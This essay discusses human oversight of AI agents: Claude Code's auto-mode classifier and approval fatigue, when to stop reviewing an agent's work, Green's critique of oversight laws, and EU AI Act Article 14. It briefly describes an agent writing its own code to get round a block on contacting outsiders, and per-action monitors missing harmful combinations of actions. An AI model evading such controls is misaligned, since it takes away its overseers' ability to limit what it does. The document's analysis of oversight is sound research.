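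Until August 2026, Claude Code asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the requests. The high approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are safe. Stronger evidence comes from a test reported by the software site Hyrax, in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically checked each command caught 937 of the 1,053 (89%).

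Anthropic has since made the classifier the default on most subscription plans. It intervenes only when an action looks irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In this test, replacing the person with an automatic check made the work safer. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

People still contribute to Claude Code's work, though. According to Hyrax, users reject 39% of the plans it proposes. They probably reject some of them because they have changed their minds, but they evidently pay more attention to a plan than to a command that comes after fifty others. A plan also makes it easiest for them to see that the agent has misunderstood the goal.

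Irreversible actions can be hard to identify. If an agent deletes only a file's backup or overwrites only the original, a copy remains. If it does both, the file is lost, and a check that looks at one action at a time could miss this.

### Widening autonomy as a record builds up

An organisation can also start an AI with little autonomy and give it more as it proves reliable. Claude Code's users seem to do this on their own. Experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but they also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, according to a summary by jc-aiwiki. They have apparently moved from checking every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. Anthropic interprets this as a steady build-up of trust, and argues that people still give models less freedom than the models can handle.

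How long an AI's record of success should be before people stop reviewing its work depends on what a failure would cost. If an AI completes n similar tasks without failing, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 successes in a row suggest a rate below 1%. But suppose a failure costs $1 million and a $20 review catches 60% of failures. Review saves money if the AI fails more than once in 30,000 tasks, and it would take about 90,000 successes in a row to rule out a failure rate that high. When failures are this expensive, a few months without one are little reason to drop the review.

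The record also has to come from the same system in the same setting. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body tests an agent and sets the highest level of autonomy it may have. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing the model, its tools or its environment. Renewal matters because a new environment can change how well a system performs. Google's mammogram system, for example, would have recalled far too many women at London sites with newer equipment.

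### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues against building the most autonomous systems, which it defines as those that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. After reviewing values such as privacy, safety and security, the paper concludes that the more control users give up, the greater the risk to people. For example, developers can block an agent from contacting outsiders if they control which code it can run, but an agent that writes its own code may find a way round the block. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks, and they prefer agents that leave people some control.

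The review's main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way to North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example strongly supports keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, because an error could hardly do more harm, and people had a separate source of information and enough time to use it. It is a much weaker argument for keeping people in charge of a coding agent in a closed test environment, where a mistake may waste a few minutes. The review lists kinds of risk without measuring how often they cause harm, or how much harm people cause when they keep control.

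Zou and colleagues see the need for human involvement as more temporary. Writing in 2025, they wanted developers to prioritize human-agent systems because agents were unreliable, misread vague requests and couldn't be held legally accountable. They expected the best amount of human involvement to fall as AI improved. Agents have improved a great deal since, so by their reasoning the best amount is probably already lower.

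They also respond to people who see the human as a bottleneck. They accept that human feedback can be wrong, slow and expensive, but argue that even imperfect feedback often contains knowledge the AI lacks. They add that an agent can do most of the work alone and consult a person only at critical points, and that the person's time may cost less than the errors it prevents.

Those replies hold only if the person improves the result. If review lowered the success rate from 90% to 88%, it would not be worthwhile however serious a failure was, and higher stakes would strengthen the case for removing the reviewer. An exception would be a reviewer who causes small failures but prevents disastrous ones. Blockchain News reports that Anthropic's researchers oppose rules that would require human approval of every action, because they expect such rules to slow work without making it safer. Anthropic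 benefits from this view because it sells agents, but the test of dangerous commands supports the view.

### Oversight that doesn't work

Governments often require human oversight without checking whether people can provide it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input.

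Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. An agency can evade a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". People with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London thought matches from a facial recognition system were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and often treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

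The second criticism is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look safe and moves the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose and sold the system more responsible than the investigators. Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

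The first criticism is too broad to apply to all AI. In the German screening study, radiologists who took a second look after an AI alert found 204 cancers. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Oversight can work when people have information the system lacks and a good way to use it. Green accepts that better design could help, such as asking people for their own judgement first, but doubts that training can remove their tendency to over-rely on machines.

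Another reply is that a person handling a case might notice that the applicant's file contains someone else's debts, which a public review of the algorithm won't reveal. Green's proposal allows for this, because it would keep human oversight where there is evidence that it works. The second criticism is harder to answer, since even effective oversight can give senior officials someone else to blame.

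### Reasons other than performance

People may have a right to be involved even when they don't improve the result. The clearest case is setting the goal. For example, even if a company could perfectly predict what a traveller wants, that would not give it the right to buy the ticket for them.

Accountability is another reason to have a person supervise the AI. Zou and colleagues argue that this makes responsibility clearer, because the law can't hold the AI itself to account. But it's fair to hold supervisors responsible only if they have the authority to refuse, enough information and enough time. For example, it would be unreasonable to blame a programmer for missing one dangerous command after approving dozens of harmless ones.

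People affected by a decision may also want to know why an agency refused them a benefit, challenge the refusal and have someone consider their circumstances. Green cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Many similar laws let people ask for human review of a decision, but Green points out that they must know about this right and pursue it after the harm has happened.

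An organisation may also keep people involved so that they don't lose the skill to take over.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight has to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

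- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision, but it is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities. Even with this check, both people could make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred picture.

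Article 14 addresses part of Green's criticism by naming over-reliance as a danger. But Green cites evidence that people over-rely on the machine even after training and explicit instructions to check it, so awareness may not be enough. Article 14 itself also does not require evidence that the person's involvement improves decisions.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.
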